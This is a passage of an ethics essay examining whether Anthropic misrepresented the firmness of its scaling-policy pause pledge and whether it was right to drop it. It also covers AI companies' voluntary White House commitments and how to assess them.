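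There is much better evidence that Anthropic misrepresented how firm the pledge was. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding and unilateral, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. But the complaint was about what Anthropic would actually do, and his reply left out the most important condition, that the company would still have to want to pause.

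It is harder to say whether this was deliberate. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic benefited too much from the impression for outsiders to treat it as an accident. The benefit shows a motive, but proving intent would require evidence of what the company's leaders privately expected to do when they published the policy. Habryka himself says that Karnofsky had always described the commitment to him as weaker, so people close to the policy may have understood it differently. Even then, the company was careless if it knew what its staff were telling people and did not correct them.

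Karnofsky says that the goals came from abstract views about what would make AI safe, with little regard for what was achievable. He had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, develop the idea of such policies, and he assumed that companies would object to anything they could not do. He already thought that companies could not protect their models from states if very powerful AI arrived soon, but he hoped to "figure something out". He did not work at Anthropic then, so his account is better evidence of where the idea came from than of how carefully Anthropic's drafters made their promises.

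Anthropic warned in 2023 that the higher levels might require research breakthroughs. It said much less about whether it would be willing to pause while its rivals carried on, though the clause about finances suggests that someone had considered what a pause would cost. On Liberman's view, doubt about one's own resolve is the kind of doubt that makes a promise impermissible.

Karnofsky believes that without something like the pledge, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant as they are to jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses. Such a benefit is a good reason to make the pledge, but it gives other people no assurance that Anthropic will keep it.

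### Was Anthropic right to change course?

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, started out with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They say that Anthropic had three options:

- keep the pledge and pause if necessary, which in the company's view would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research
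- keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot
- drop the pledge openly, explain why, and add other measures

They prefer the third, because honesty is better than keeping commitments on paper that nobody will follow. Karnofsky considered a version of the second, in which Anthropic would have drafted the new policy and waited until it had to use the escape clause. He says this would not obviously have been wrong, but he thought a last-minute change would teach other companies to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

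If a company will not pause, the argument from honesty gives it a good reason to say so. The argument does not show that the company was right to be unwilling to pause, or that it had been honest before. Williams and Freund also think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they had always doubted that it would pause. They worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

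They also suggest that Anthropic might still have an obligation. If no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that would stop everyone, and they think its efforts so far fall short of what its own reasoning requires. Riedener and Schwind would reach a similar conclusion from the purpose of the pledge, which was to keep the risk low. If pausing alone no longer serves that purpose but campaigning for regulation does, Anthropic should campaign. The escape clause in the second version had promised almost exactly this.

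### Was the announcement warning enough?

Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy on the day it took effect. Mowshowitz thanks the company for saying in advance that it would not keep its word, and the announcement did give more notice than quietly releasing a model that the old policy forbade. People who were counting on a future pause now know not to, but the warning came too late for anyone who had already taken a job at Anthropic, or refrained from opposing the company, because of the pledge. On Scanlon's principles, a warning can be enough for people who merely formed expectations, but not for anyone to whom Anthropic gave a deliberate assurance.

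The warning may also have come late. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and during that time Anthropic published a version that still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky's opinion was not the company's decision, and Anthropic did not have to announce every internal argument. But if its leaders had already decided not to pause alone when they published that version, they were like a borrower who decides in the ninth month not to repay and says nothing until the twelfth. Whether the warning was late therefore depends on when they decided.

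### Pledges to the White House

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing models for dangers and protecting their weights. The promisee is easier to identify here, because the companies made the commitments to a government that had asked for them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 indicators based on the commitments. A company received a 1 on an indicator if the researchers found enough evidence in what it had published by the end of 2024, and a 0 otherwise. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored 0%.

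These low scores mostly show how little outsiders could check, not that companies broke their promises about half the time. As Wang and colleagues point out, a company could keep a promise without publishing proof, and only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. Some of the companies scored on protecting weights hardly develop models. Other commitments, such as the one to "empower" trust and safety teams, were so vague that it is difficult to say what would breach them.

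Suppose several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with a president, promising to hire outside auditors and set up safety committees, and he called it morally binding although no court could enforce it. A promise can be morally binding without being legally binding, but the president could not make this one morally binding just by saying it was. Whether it was morally binding would depend on whether the companies had given anyone the right to hold them to it. If they had given that right only to the president, he could release them from the promise, whatever the public thought.

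The companies could hardly claim they were unable to keep such an accord, since any of them could hire an auditor or set up a committee. If a company signed without meaning to do either, the accord's lack of legal force would not excuse it, because on Ayres and Klass's view it would still have misrepresented its intentions.
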